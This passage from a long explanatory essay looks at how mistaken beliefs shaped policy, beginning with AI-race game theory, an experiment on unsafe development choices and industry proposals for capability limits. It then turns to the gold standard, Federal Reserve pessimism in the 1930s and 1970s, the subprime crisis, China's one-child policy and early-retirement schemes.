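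This example doesn't depend on a wrong belief, and it may also explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita says such requests needn't be purely public-spirited, because common rules relieve a company of the pressure to match its rivals. The request is then both sincere and self-interested.

A legislator who assumes that limiting computing power always reduces risk could make a small industry more dangerous. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra computing power can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of it on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can all help in some circumstances.

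### What happened when people played the race

These models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how 338 people recruited online actually behaved. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

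Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, in which a winner lost everything earned in the game. For someone who always chose unsafe development, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two people who always played safe could expect about 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe development would each face a 90% chance of losing everything. Participants in that group still often chose unsafe development.

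Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90% group didn't play significantly safer than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict who played unsafely. The strongest pattern the researchers found when they explored the data afterwards was imitation. If the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafely.

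The evidence for fear of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, being behind if anything lowered the odds of another unsafe choice. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much competition contributed to the unsafe play.

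Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt other people, so real developers may have less reason to be careful. But they also have lawyers, boards and months to think, which may make them more careful. If the imitation is real and extends to governments, a false report that a rival is cutting corners could be as dangerous as an exaggerated claim about the prize.

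### Shared limits

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for the gains, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Correcting mistaken beliefs can reduce the pressure from the contest if decision-makers exaggerate the prize or wrongly think a rival is racing. It does little about the harm to others, which requires liability or an agreement. An agreement also helps with the contest when the prize really is large.

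On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits on AI development based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

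The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes a statement that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". A company that thought any delay would lose it a decisive prize wouldn't have paused, although a short pause may have hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than the statement implies.

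OpenAI's proposal resembles an outcome in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms and a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race while their AI is below the threshold, and once they reach it they can advance only as fast as it rises. This outcome is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their AI can do. That is also the proposal's main weakness, because each company would measure perplexity on its own private code, and neither of OpenAI's essays named an outside body to check the results.

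Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that companies' scores aren't comparable if each company uses different code. He also warned that limiting perplexity alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, and that this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. That difference arose after the first stage of training, so a company could keep to the limit and still go on racing. Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

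The payoff table gives a rough idea of how good inspections would have to be. With a prize of 100, a party that secretly breaks the agreement gets 75, compared with 70 for keeping it. If inspectors catch it early enough for the rival to start racing too, it gets 55. Cheating is therefore worse on average than complying once the chance of being caught this early exceeds 25%. With a prize of 50, nobody gains by cheating first, and inspections are useful mainly because they reassure each side about the other.

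An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and the White House accord is voluntary. An American official who thinks China is racing for a prize of 100 will see a binding limit at home as a loss of 20, the difference between 55 and 35. If the official learns that the prize is only 50, the loss shrinks to 10. The loss disappears only if China is careful too, and the official would need a way to know that.

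## Wrong doctrines about money: the gold standard and the inflation of the 1970s

It may take years to find out whether today's officials are wrong about the AI race. Older economic beliefs are easier to judge because historians know what followed and can read what officials said in private. Many economists blame two doctrines about money for much of the harm done by the Great Depression of the 1930s and the high inflation of the 1970s. One was that a country must keep its currency tied to gold even if this raises unemployment. The other was that a central bank can do little about a slump, or about inflation once it has taken hold. The same three tests as before (records of belief, people who believed otherwise, and self-interest) help show whether these beliefs caused the harm.

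### How a fixed gold price pushed prices down

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Most countries also required the bank to hold gold worth a set share of the currency it had issued, usually close to 40%.

Suppose a central bank has issued $250 million against $100 million of gold, and foreigners withdraw $10 million of it. At that ratio, the remaining $90 million can back only $225 million of currency, so the bank has to take $25 million out of circulation, 2.5 times the gold it lost. With a tenth less money, people spend less and prices fall. If prices fall by 10%, a factory that sold shirts for $10 and paid $8 in wages for each now gets $9. Its margin per shirt halves unless wages fall too, and wages fell slowly in the 1930s. A farmer who owes $1,000 has to sell 11% more grain to repay it. In theory, lower prices would eventually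 make the country's exports cheap enough to bring the gold back.

A country that lost gold had to cut its money supply. A country that gained gold was supposed to issue more money and let its prices rise, but nothing forced it to. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, agree with the historian Peter Temin that this asymmetry was the system's worst flaw. France's share of the gold held by 24 countries rose from 15% in 1928 to 32% in 1932, while French prices fell. The United States held more than 40% throughout. The Fed tightened policy in 1928, largely to curb stock speculation, and the supply of currency and bank reserves fell by about 6% over the next two years while US gold reserves grew by more than 10%. Countries that lost gold to France and the United States still had to cut their own money supplies.

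*Did France Cause the Great Depression?* calculates that central banks could have avoided the fall in world prices simply by keeping the same gold backing for their currencies as in 1928. It attributes somewhat more of the fall to France than to the United States. If this is right, the gold standard made a worldwide slump possible, but France and the United States, which held the most gold, did much of the damage by hoarding it.

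### Britain's return in 1925

Britain suspended the gold standard during the First World War and restored it in May 1925 at the pre-war price of gold. John Maynard Keynes objected that this would make the pound too expensive. Suppose British goods cost 10% more than American ones at the restored rate. British exporters then lose sales, and gold flows out until British prices and wages have fallen by about 9%. A lower value for the pound would have closed the gap without cutting wages.

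The decision wasn't foolish, given what officials knew in 1925. The gold standard had worked for more than thirty years before the war without a major crisis, and serious inflation had followed in much of Europe after governments suspended it. Returning to the old rate also showed lenders that a government would not inflate away its debts, which could make the next war cheaper to finance. Officials mistakenly assumed that the system would work as well after the war as before it, although Keynes had given them a specific reason to doubt this. Staying on gold was much harder to defend by the mid-1930s, because officials could see what had happened in countries that left.

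### Countries that left gold earlier recovered earlier

Bernanke and James list when countries joined and left the gold standard, counting a devaluation as leaving:

| Country | Returned to gold | Left gold |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | April 1924 | September 1931 |
| Britain | May 1925 | September 1931 |
| United States | June 1919 | March–April 1933 |
| Belgium | October 1926 | March 1935 |
| Netherlands | April 1925 | October 1936 |
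| France | 1926–28 | October 1936 |

Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries by how far their currencies had fallen against gold between 1929 and 1935, and by how much industry produced in 1935. The line that best fits their data is

production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935

with both measured as a percentage of their 1929 level. Britain's currency had fallen to 59, so the line predicts production of 113, or 13% above 1929. For France, which had not devalued, it predicts 85. Differences in devaluation account for about 56% of the variation in production. Belgium, France and the Netherlands were all still producing less in 1935 than in 1929.

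*The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression* (Bernanke, 1994) compares a larger group of up to 26 countries and finds a similar result. From 1932 to 1935, manufacturing output grew faster in countries off gold than in countries still on it, and the cumulative gap reached about 36%. The gap in employment was about 35%. Wholesale prices rose faster, or fell more slowly, in the countries off gold, by about nine percentage points a year. Bernanke found no country that recovered significantly while on gold.

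A weak economy has more reason to devalue its currency than a strong one, so differences in countries' initial economic health should make leaving gold look worse in these comparisons than it was. The countries that left in 1931 had done about as well in 1929 and 1930 as those that stayed. In all the countries Eichengreen and Sachs studied, devaluation came before recovery.

Part of the gap may reflect harm to the countries that stayed. Eichengreen and Sachs found that countries that devalued tended to gain gold, which drained it from other countries and forced prices there down further. One country's success therefore doesn't prove that all could have succeeded the same way. In their model, devaluation by every country at once does nothing if money supplies stay the same. But if central banks issue more money against their gold, which is now worth more in their own currencies, interest rates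 fall and output rises everywhere. Leaving gold helped because it allowed governments to create more money.

*The ends of 27 big depressions* (2024) supports this, using more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations to examine how countries recovered. Where a country left gold on a clear date, people soon came to expect higher inflation, and several statistical methods suggest that leaving was the cause. If people expect prices to rise, a loan at a given interest rate costs them less in real terms, so they have more reason to borrow and spend.

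### Why France held on until 1936

France is the best test of whether belief mattered, because it kept the gold standard for five years after Britain gave it up. In *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, Eichengreen and Temin (2000) argue that a "mentality of the gold standard" was pervasive among leaders of the period, who reinforced it in how they talked to each other. Bernanke writes that nearly everyone in French politics, even the Communists, thought sound money and austerity were the best long-run remedies for the Depression. At a 1933 world economic conference in London, delegates from the countries still on gold blamed the world's troubles on a lack of sound money, while Britain and its partners called for higher prices and expansion.

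The French had learned this belief from several crises of the franc between 1922 and 1926, which left the public and officials unwilling even to consider devaluation. Eichengreen and Sachs noticed a general pattern. Countries that had suffered inflation in the early 1920s and couldn't restore their currencies' pre-war values later defended gold hardest, while countries that had restored them, such as Britain, gave up gold more readily in the 1930s. This makes the comparison between countries more convincing, because their attitudes to gold came largely from what had happened to them a decade earlier, not from the state of their economies in 1931.

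Self-interest explains the French choice less well. Falling prices benefit people who own bonds or have secure salaries, and Bernanke mentions that France wanted to preserve the bargains it had struck between social groups when it stabilised the franc. But the Communists had little reason to protect bondholders. If devaluation helped the country that did it, even if it hurt that country's neighbours, a selfish but well-informed French government should have been among the first to devalue. A politician who privately doubted the doctrine might still have defended it because voters believed it, but the choice would then have depended on the voters' mistake.

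Some of what went wrong had causes other than doctrine. After Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, depositors in many countries feared that their own banks would fail or their currencies would be devalued. Their withdrawals made both more likely. A central bank then needed to lend freely to save the banks, but also to restrict credit to keep its gold. It could do little unless it left the gold standard. Such a crisis could have forced a government off gold whatever it believed.

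That is roughly what happened to Britain, where a financial crisis ended the policy six years after Keynes's warning. Afterward, there was almost no talk of returning to gold. Several other countries then left by choice. The United States left in 1933, soon after Franklin Roosevelt became president. The economist Irving Fisher had urged him to put higher prices ahead of the exchange rate, and according to Bernanke, he eventually took that advice. Eichengreen and Temin credit the defeat of the gold standard more to mass politics than to new economic theory, because voters would not put up with its effects indefinitely. Most governments kept trying to balance their budgets long after they had left gold.

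### What the Federal Reserve thought it could do in the 1930s

Another belief that made the Depression worse was that there was little more the Fed could usefully do. Many Fed officials thought this throughout 1929 to 1933, while the US money stock fell by 26%, prices by 25% and output by 27%. Romer and Romer (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, argue that the Fed has done more harm by underestimating its own power than by overestimating it.

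The Fed consists of a board in Washington and twelve regional reserve banks. In the summer of 1930, the New York bank proposed to expand the money supply, and most of the other reserve banks opposed the idea. One opponent argued that making "cheap and redundant" credit even cheaper would not speed up a recovery. Another said that "the consequences of … an economic debauch are inevitable", meaning that the country had to suffer for the excesses of the 1920s. Opponents also worried that a failed attempt would damage the Fed's credibility, and that a successful one would set off new speculation.

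Credit was expensive between 1929 and 1933 because prices fell by about 7% a year. If a business borrowed $100 for a year at 3% while its prices fell by 7%, it had to sell nearly 11% more goods to repay the loan than it would have had to sell to raise $100 when it borrowed. Officials who watched only the stated interest rate could not see this, and opponents thought credit was cheap because that rate was low.

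In 1932 the Fed began a programme of buying government bonds, which puts new money into the banking system, but it soon stopped. George Harrison, the head of the New York Fed, told its directors that it was better to save their "ammunition" until banks and businesses were likely to respond. In 1935 the Fed's head, Marriner Eccles, told Congress that "one cannot push a string". Even during the recession of 1937, the Fed's policy committee concluded that effective remedies had to come from elsewhere.

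Romer and Romer took most of these statements from internal minutes and memoranda, so they are good evidence of what officials believed. The statements also show that officials thought money had some effects. In 1936–37 the Fed doubled the reserves that banks had to hold because it feared inflation, although the economy was still depressed. Officials seem to have believed that more money could raise prices and encourage speculation but could not put people back to work.

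Scholars disagree about why the Fed was passive. According to Bernanke and James, Temin thinks the gold standard constrained even the United States, because any attempt to expand would have made gold flow out. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz held that the Fed could have protected the money supply but failed to, and that power within the Fed was so divided in the early 1930s that doing nothing was easier than acting. Eichengreen (2002) reports in *Still Fettered After All These Years* that the nearest thing to a consensus is that central banks made mistakes and the international system spread their effects. Harrison's stated reasons for stopping the purchases in 1932 were mainly about whether they would work, which suggests that gold was not the whole explanation.

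### Two reserve banks in one state

Mississippi allows an unusually direct comparison of officials with different beliefs. When Congress created the Fed, it put part of the state under the Atlanta reserve bank and the rest under the St. Louis reserve bank. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) uses this border to study the panic that hit the state's banks in late 1930.

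The Atlanta bank believed in lending to banks in trouble, and it did so quickly. Richardson and Troost explain that the St. Louis bank followed the real bills doctrine, which holds that a central bank should lend only against short-term loans that pay for goods on their way to market. Credit then shrinks whenever trade shrinks. Believers thought this was healthy, but critics think it makes a slump worse. St. Louis did not speed up its lending during the panic.

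Banks in Atlanta's part of the state failed less often, especially during the panic. Richardson and Troost found that lending there also held up better, commerce shrank less and recovery began earlier. The two reserve banks operated under the same law, in the same state and during the same crisis, so differences in self-interest are unlikely to explain why they acted differently. For example, commercial banks owned both reserve banks and earn less when interest rates are low, which might have given both reserve banks a reason to keep credit tight, but Atlanta still lent.

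The study shows that emergency loans can save banks, which makes it hard to argue that the Fed was powerless. It does not show that the Fed could have ended the Depression.

The Fed never really corrected its mistake in the 1930s. The money supply began to grow quickly again because gold flowed into the country and the Treasury let the inflow add to it. In December 1937, seven years after the dispute over New York's proposal, the Fed was still basing its decisions on the belief that it could do little. That belief had done less harm in the meantime mainly because the Treasury's decisions mattered more.

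### The 4% floor

The inflation of the 1970s began with the opposite mistake. In the mid-1960s, officials thought they could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting slightly higher inflation, so they expanded the economy too far. Romer and Romer argue that once inflation had risen, pessimism kept the Fed from bringing it down.

Officials expected the mild recession of 1969–70 to reduce inflation, but it didn't. In May 1971 a staff economist told the policy committee that there seemed to be "something like a 4 per cent floor" under inflation, and that monetary policy could not break through it and should not try. The next month the chairman, Arthur Burns, told colleagues that even much higher unemployment would not appreciably slow the rise in wages and costs. He wanted the government to limit wage and price increases directly. President Richard Nixon imposed such controls in August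 1971, and inflation rose sharply as the government lifted them.

Burns's successor, William Miller, took the same view in 1978. He told Congress that three years of high unemployment had been costly and that inflation was still a serious problem. At Miller's last meeting as chairman, in July 1979, the staff predicted that "rising unemployment will do little to damp inflation".

Officials never denied that tight enough money would eventually reduce inflation, but they thought it would put so many people out of work that it was neither desirable nor politically possible. Someone who cares more about unemployment than inflation could make the same choice with a correct economic model, so this is a less clear example of a mistaken belief than the gold standard. But the officials' view rested partly on the factual belief that even a large rise in unemployment would barely reduce inflation, which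 turned out to be wrong.

### Bad data, political pressure and oil

One rival account blames the data. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. Like the neutral interest rate in today's dispute at the Fed, it can only be estimated. A simple formula shows how a wrong estimate could have misled officials:

yearly change in inflation = −0.5 × (unemployment − natural rate)

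Suppose unemployment is 6% and officials think the natural rate of unemployment is 4%. They expect inflation to fall by one point a year, but it stays the same. Either the natural rate is really 6%, or unemployment has almost no effect on inflation.

| Explanation | Unemployment stays at 6% | Unemployment rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The natural rate is 6% | Inflation stays the same | Inflation falls by 1 point a year |
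| Unemployment has almost no effect | Inflation stays the same | Inflation stays the same |

The two explanations differ only in the last column. Romer and Romer say that Burns and his colleagues chose the second explanation in 1971 when they should have considered the first. That choice left them no reason to let unemployment rise further, so they were unlikely to find out that they were wrong. Bad data therefore mostly adds to the Romers' account by explaining where the pessimism came from. Romer and Romer cite a study by Giorgio Primiceri in which policymakers who learn reasonably from the data could have reached the same belief.

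This excuse is weaker by 1978. Unemployment had reached 9% in 1975, and consumer price inflation fell from 11% in 1974 to under 6% in 1976. Some of that fall happened because an oil shock had passed, but the drop should still have made Miller less sure that a weak economy doesn't slow inflation.

Political pressure is a stronger rival explanation. Nixon wanted low unemployment before the 1972 election and pushed Burns for easy money, as White House recordings show. That pressure would have made it convenient for Burns to believe that tight money was useless. But Burns said the same thing in the Fed's private meetings as in public, and he complained in those meetings that the administration had been too slow to act on wages and prices. That is evidence that he was sincere, though he may have come to believe it because it suited him.

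The change of chairman in 1979 comes closest to a comparison between people with different beliefs. President Jimmy Carter appointed Miller in 1978 and replaced him with Paul Volcker in August 1979, little more than a year before an election. Volcker had told the Senate that there was no substitute for monetary discipline, and he let interest rates rise far higher than Miller had. Pressure from the White House does not easily explain this change in policy, since Carter was president under both chairmen. However, voters had become much angrier about inflation by then, so tight money was politically easier for Volcker than it would have been for Burns.

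Oil helps explain why inflation peaked so high in the 1970s, but not why the Fed had given up on reducing it. The staff economist described the 4% floor more than two years before the first oil shock. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled in 1979–80. If energy is 8% of consumer spending and its price rises by 50%, overall prices rise by 4%. Inflation then returns to normal unless wages and other prices rise in response, which depends partly on the central bank.

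### What it took to bring inflation down

Under Volcker, consumer price inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983. Paul Romer (2019), who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2018, calls this episode the clean test of the claim that monetary policy doesn't matter. Oil prices also eased after 1981, so the test isn't perfectly clean, but inflation fell much too far for the 1979 staff prediction to be right.

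The pessimists had been right that reducing inflation would hurt. Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, the highest since the Depression. *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* identifies six times after the Second World War when the Fed in effect decided to cause a recession to reduce inflation, and finds that unemployment rose by two percentage points on average.

The error lasted about eight years, from 1971 to 1979, when a new chairman ended it. By then inflation was bad enough for the country to accept a harsh remedy. He needed no new theory, because officials had agreed all along that tight money would work in principle. The delay made the remedy harsher. In 1971 the Fed might have needed to reduce inflation by only two points, and in the formula above, reducing it by ten takes five times as much extra unemployment. The real ratio was probably different, because people's expectations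 of inflation matter too, and nobody knows how much of the recession an earlier start would have avoided.

Volcker was confident and succeeded, but central bankers can also be too confident. Romer and Romer also praise William McChesney Martin, who ran the Fed from 1951 to 1970 and believed strongly in its power. But inflation began to climb in his last years there, when officials were overconfident about how far they could reduce unemployment. Romer and Romer conclude that understanding what monetary policy can and can't do matters more for central bankers than whether they are optimists or pessimists by temperament.

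### The same argument after 2008

Ben Bernanke became chairman of the Fed in 2006, after years of research on the Depression. Romer and Romer report that during the financial crisis, Fed leaders believed they could prevent a collapse and acted aggressively. That suggests they had learned something from the 1930s.

After the recession ended, though, some heads of regional reserve banks began to sound like their predecessors. One asked why the Fed should supply billions more when so much money was already "lying fallow". Another said monetary policy couldn't retrain a carpenter as a nurse. Bernanke's view was milder, but in 2012 he said the Fed had set "a high hurdle" for using its newer tools, such as buying bonds on a large scale.

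In September 2012 the Fed decided to use those tools more forcefully. Its forecasts showed similar inflation and considerably lower unemployment than in November 2011, when it had taken no substantial new action, so the economic outlook gave it less reason to act than before. Romer and Romer infer that officials had probably changed their minds about the tools' effectiveness or drawbacks, but warn that it was too early to say whether the earlier caution had been a mistake. If it was, the Fed corrected it within about two years of the policies Romer and Romer question, without a new chairman or another crisis.

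## Wrong models of housing, population and the supply of jobs

Fed officials in the 1930s misunderstood what their own tools could do. Mortgage analysts in 2005, by contrast, knew quite well what would happen to risky home loans if American house prices fell, but they thought a national fall was very unlikely. Chinese planners, European governments and American critics of automation have also relied on specific forecasts or assumptions that turned out to be wrong or doubtful.

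### What analysts foresaw if house prices fell

The loans that caused most of the trouble were subprime mortgages, made mainly to people with past credit problems. Banks bundled them into securities and sold these to investors. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, asked why so many skilled people bought them. They split the problem in two:

growth in foreclosures = effect of house prices on foreclosures × change in house prices

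An investor could have been wrong about either factor. In August 2005 one large investment bank published five scenarios for house prices and gave each a probability:

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

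In the meltdown scenario, the bank expected losses of 17.1% of the money lent. House prices then fell slightly faster than in that scenario, and by 2008 expected losses on similar loans were between 17% and 22%. The bank had judged the first factor almost perfectly. But a 5% chance of losing 17.1% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the expected loss, which a slightly higher interest rate would cover. A 30% chance would have added 5.1 points, and investors would probably have refused to buy at 2005 prices.

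Analysts at another bank wrote that "the risk of a national decline of home prices appears remote", because prices had not fallen year over year since at least 1972. A third bank's analysts objected that prices had fallen in that period after adjusting for inflation.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's seems to have made the opposite mistake. It considered a fall in house prices of 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, and predicted losses of 5.8% on loans made in 2005. One of the banks predicted more than twice that for the same scenario. The agency remained optimistic about subprime mortgages because it thought a crash would do little damage, and the bank because it didn't expect one, so changing their minds would have taken different arguments.

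The analysts had some excuse, because their records of subprime loans began around 1998 and covered almost no periods of falling prices. But Gerardi and colleagues show that analysts could have seen the danger even in data from good years. They built a model from Massachusetts property records for 2000–04 and then entered the actual house prices for the years that followed. The model predicted about 85% of the foreclosures among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005.

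In a comment published with the paper, the economist Deborah Lucas doubted that the banks' reports show what anyone believed. Research reports help banks sell securities, and forecasting a likely crash would have meant telling clients to sell. Lucas thought many investors knew they could lose heavily and took the risk deliberately. We can't tell from the reports whether she was right, because an analyst who expected prices to rise and one who was paid to say so could have written the same thing.

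### Using bankers' own homes to tell beliefs from incentives

Lucas's objection doesn't apply to Cheng and colleagues' study of mortgage managers' own homes, because a banker who is paid to sound optimistic has no reason to overpay for a house. The study covered 400 managers, 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. The stock analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so a difference between them and the managers is less likely to be due only to bankers having money to spend.

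Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold early, bought less and earned better returns than the others. They should also have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, because they would have known that their bonuses wouldn't last.

| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of second or more expensive homes in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
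| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Price of homes bought in 2004–06, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return from 2000 to 2010, compared with simply keeping the homes owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers failed all four tests. Some of the differences are small, and on the last test only the gap with the stock analysts is statistically reliable.

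A comparison within mortgage finance gives stronger evidence. People who sold mortgage securities did about six percentage points worse with their own homes than people who bought the securities. The sellers should have done better if they had knowingly sold bad securities to unsuspecting customers. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse with their homes than people at the firms that performed best.

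These were mid-level managers, so their bosses may have known more. In an earlier draft, Cheng and colleagues found that property lawyers did better with their homes than the managers did. The lawyers may have understood the market well enough to see the danger, or at least been more careful, but they may also have had access to better deals.

A law that forces bankers to keep a share of each security they make will stop them from making securities they know are bad, but not bad ones they believe are good. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing how bankers are paid may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

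### Greenspan's "flaw in the model"

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until early 2006, had shown good judgement in 1996 when he persuaded colleagues not to raise rates. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that he had been partly wrong to oppose regulating some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). He also admitted to a "flaw in the model" by which he understood the world (Texas Public Radio, 2008). In that model, self-interest led banks to protect their shareholders better than any regulator could. Greenspan said he had seen it work very well for 40 years.

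The model holds only if banks want to protect their shareholders and know what threatens them. Greenspan thought lenders lacked the motive, because they sold their loans on so quickly that they saw no need to check them. The evidence from the managers' homes suggests that many bankers also failed to recognise the threat.

An admission made after a disaster is weak evidence of what caused it. Admitting to a mistaken theory is less embarrassing than admitting to having ignored a warning, and Greenspan acknowledged at the hearing that a Fed governor, Edward Gramlich, had raised the problem of abusive lending with him around 2000. But Greenspan had publicly defended the same view of regulation since at least 1994, long before he needed an excuse, and he had no obvious financial reason to hold it, so the belief probably did influence his decisions. It is much less certain that stricter rules would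 have prevented the crisis, because they would not have changed investors' expectations of house prices.

### Population projections and the one-child policy

In 1980 China's government began to limit couples to one child, with exceptions that it later widened. The leaders wanted income per person to rise quickly. They reasoned, much as in the lump-of-labour belief, as if output were fixed, so that fewer people would mean more for each. Fewer births do raise income per person for about twenty years, because children consume without producing. After that, the workforce is smaller than it would have been.

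The scientific case for the one-child policy came from Song Jian, a missile scientist who, unlike most Chinese population experts, had access to computers. In *Missile Science, Population Science*, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2005) argues that Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, whose 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* had warned that the world was running out of resources, and persuaded China's leaders that a one-child rule was the only solution. Marketplace (2010), drawing on Greenhalgh's book about the policy, reports that Song "wowed" officials with computer projections at important meetings.

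Song projected that China would have over 3 billion people by 2050 if women went on having three children each. A population stays level in the long run at about 2.1 births per woman. At three, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and the population nearly triples in three generations. The assumption that the birth rate would stay at three was weak, because it had fallen from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

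Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) calculate in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* that at least 70% of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the policy began. They attribute most of this early fall to a 1970s campaign that was already coercive, limiting couples to two children in cities and three in the countryside, so the figure doesn't prove that births would have kept falling without force.

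Other countries provide better evidence. Whyte and colleagues found 16 that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits. Their average fell from 35.6 births per thousand people in 1970 to 22.0 in 1998. Chinese officials have claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births, a figure that grew out of a study that assumed the slow decline of 1950–70 would have continued in a straight line without limits. That put China's birth rate in 1998 at 28.4. The original estimate was 338 million births prevented since 1970, but officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the number.

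China's one-child policy did enormous harm. In 1983, Chinese clinics carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, yet fertility only fluctuated for most of the 1980s. China now has a rapidly ageing population and far more young men than young women.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to Song's projections. The leaders were already considering a one-child rule in 1978, and Whyte and colleagues think the projections mainly gave them a scientific-sounding justification. China was forcing people to have fewer children before Song became involved, so politics probably explains the coercion. The projections may explain why the limit was one child instead of two. Research cited by Whyte and colleagues suggests a two-child rule with long gaps between births could have brought fertility close to the level at which a population stops growing. Leaders who knew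 this could have got most of what they wanted with far less coercion. But Song also told them that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and no two-child rule would have achieved that.

### Early retirement to make room for the young

From the 1970s, many European governments made it easier for older workers to retire early. Munnell writes in *Are Boomers Squeezing Young Workers Out of Jobs?* that the lump-of-labour belief gave these programmes an economic rationale. According to IZA World of Labor's *The effect of early retirement schemes on youth employment*, this rationale assumes that the number of jobs is fixed and that young people can easily do the work of older ones.

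The argument has a problem even if the young can do the work, because somebody has to pay the pensions. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers who each earn €30,000 a year. Fifty of them retire early on €18,000 a year, and 50 young people take their places. The pensions cost €900,000 a year, or 3% of the wage bill. If employers pay this through a tax, and cut jobs by 0.5% for each 1% rise in labour costs, 15 jobs disappear, and the policy creates 35 openings for young people instead of 50. Lower spending on unemployment benefits would offset part of the cost, but the example also assumes that a beginner can replace every retiree.

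A comparison of twelve countries, with an introduction by Gruber, Milligan and Wise, tested the belief that older workers take jobs from the young. According to NBER's *Social Security, Retirement, and Youth Employment*, the share of people aged 55 to 64 with jobs rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points over 10 to 15 years. If the belief were correct, youth employment should have fallen, but it rose by 4.7 points. The six countries with the largest increases among older workers also had the largest increases among the young.

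These averages alone are not conclusive, because a strong economy creates jobs for everyone and could hide some displacement. Differences in pension rules allow a fairer test, since they change how many older people work for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. *Social Security and Retirement Around the World*, a review of the wider research project, calls these differences a "natural laboratory". The researchers estimated the effect on young people using several methods, and each gave evidence against the lump-of-labour belief. A young person can still have to wait for a particular colleague to retire if their employer's budget is fixed, but it is a mistake to assume that the whole economy works this way.

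This mistake may not have caused the policy. Gruber and colleagues call the original reasons for the schemes "unclear" and say that people often gave the youth-jobs explanation afterwards. Early retirement let employers shed expensive staff at public expense and was popular with those who retired, so governments might have introduced it anyway. The belief may have mattered more later, since Gruber and colleagues note that people have used it to oppose ending the incentives to retire early.

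Governments may be tempted to try this again if AI reduces the hiring of young workers. The European results suggest that it would be expensive and do little to help young people, at least while the economy still creates new work for people.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of American academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group thought cybernation would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little human labour. The group believed jobs could then no longer be the main way of distributing income, so it asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

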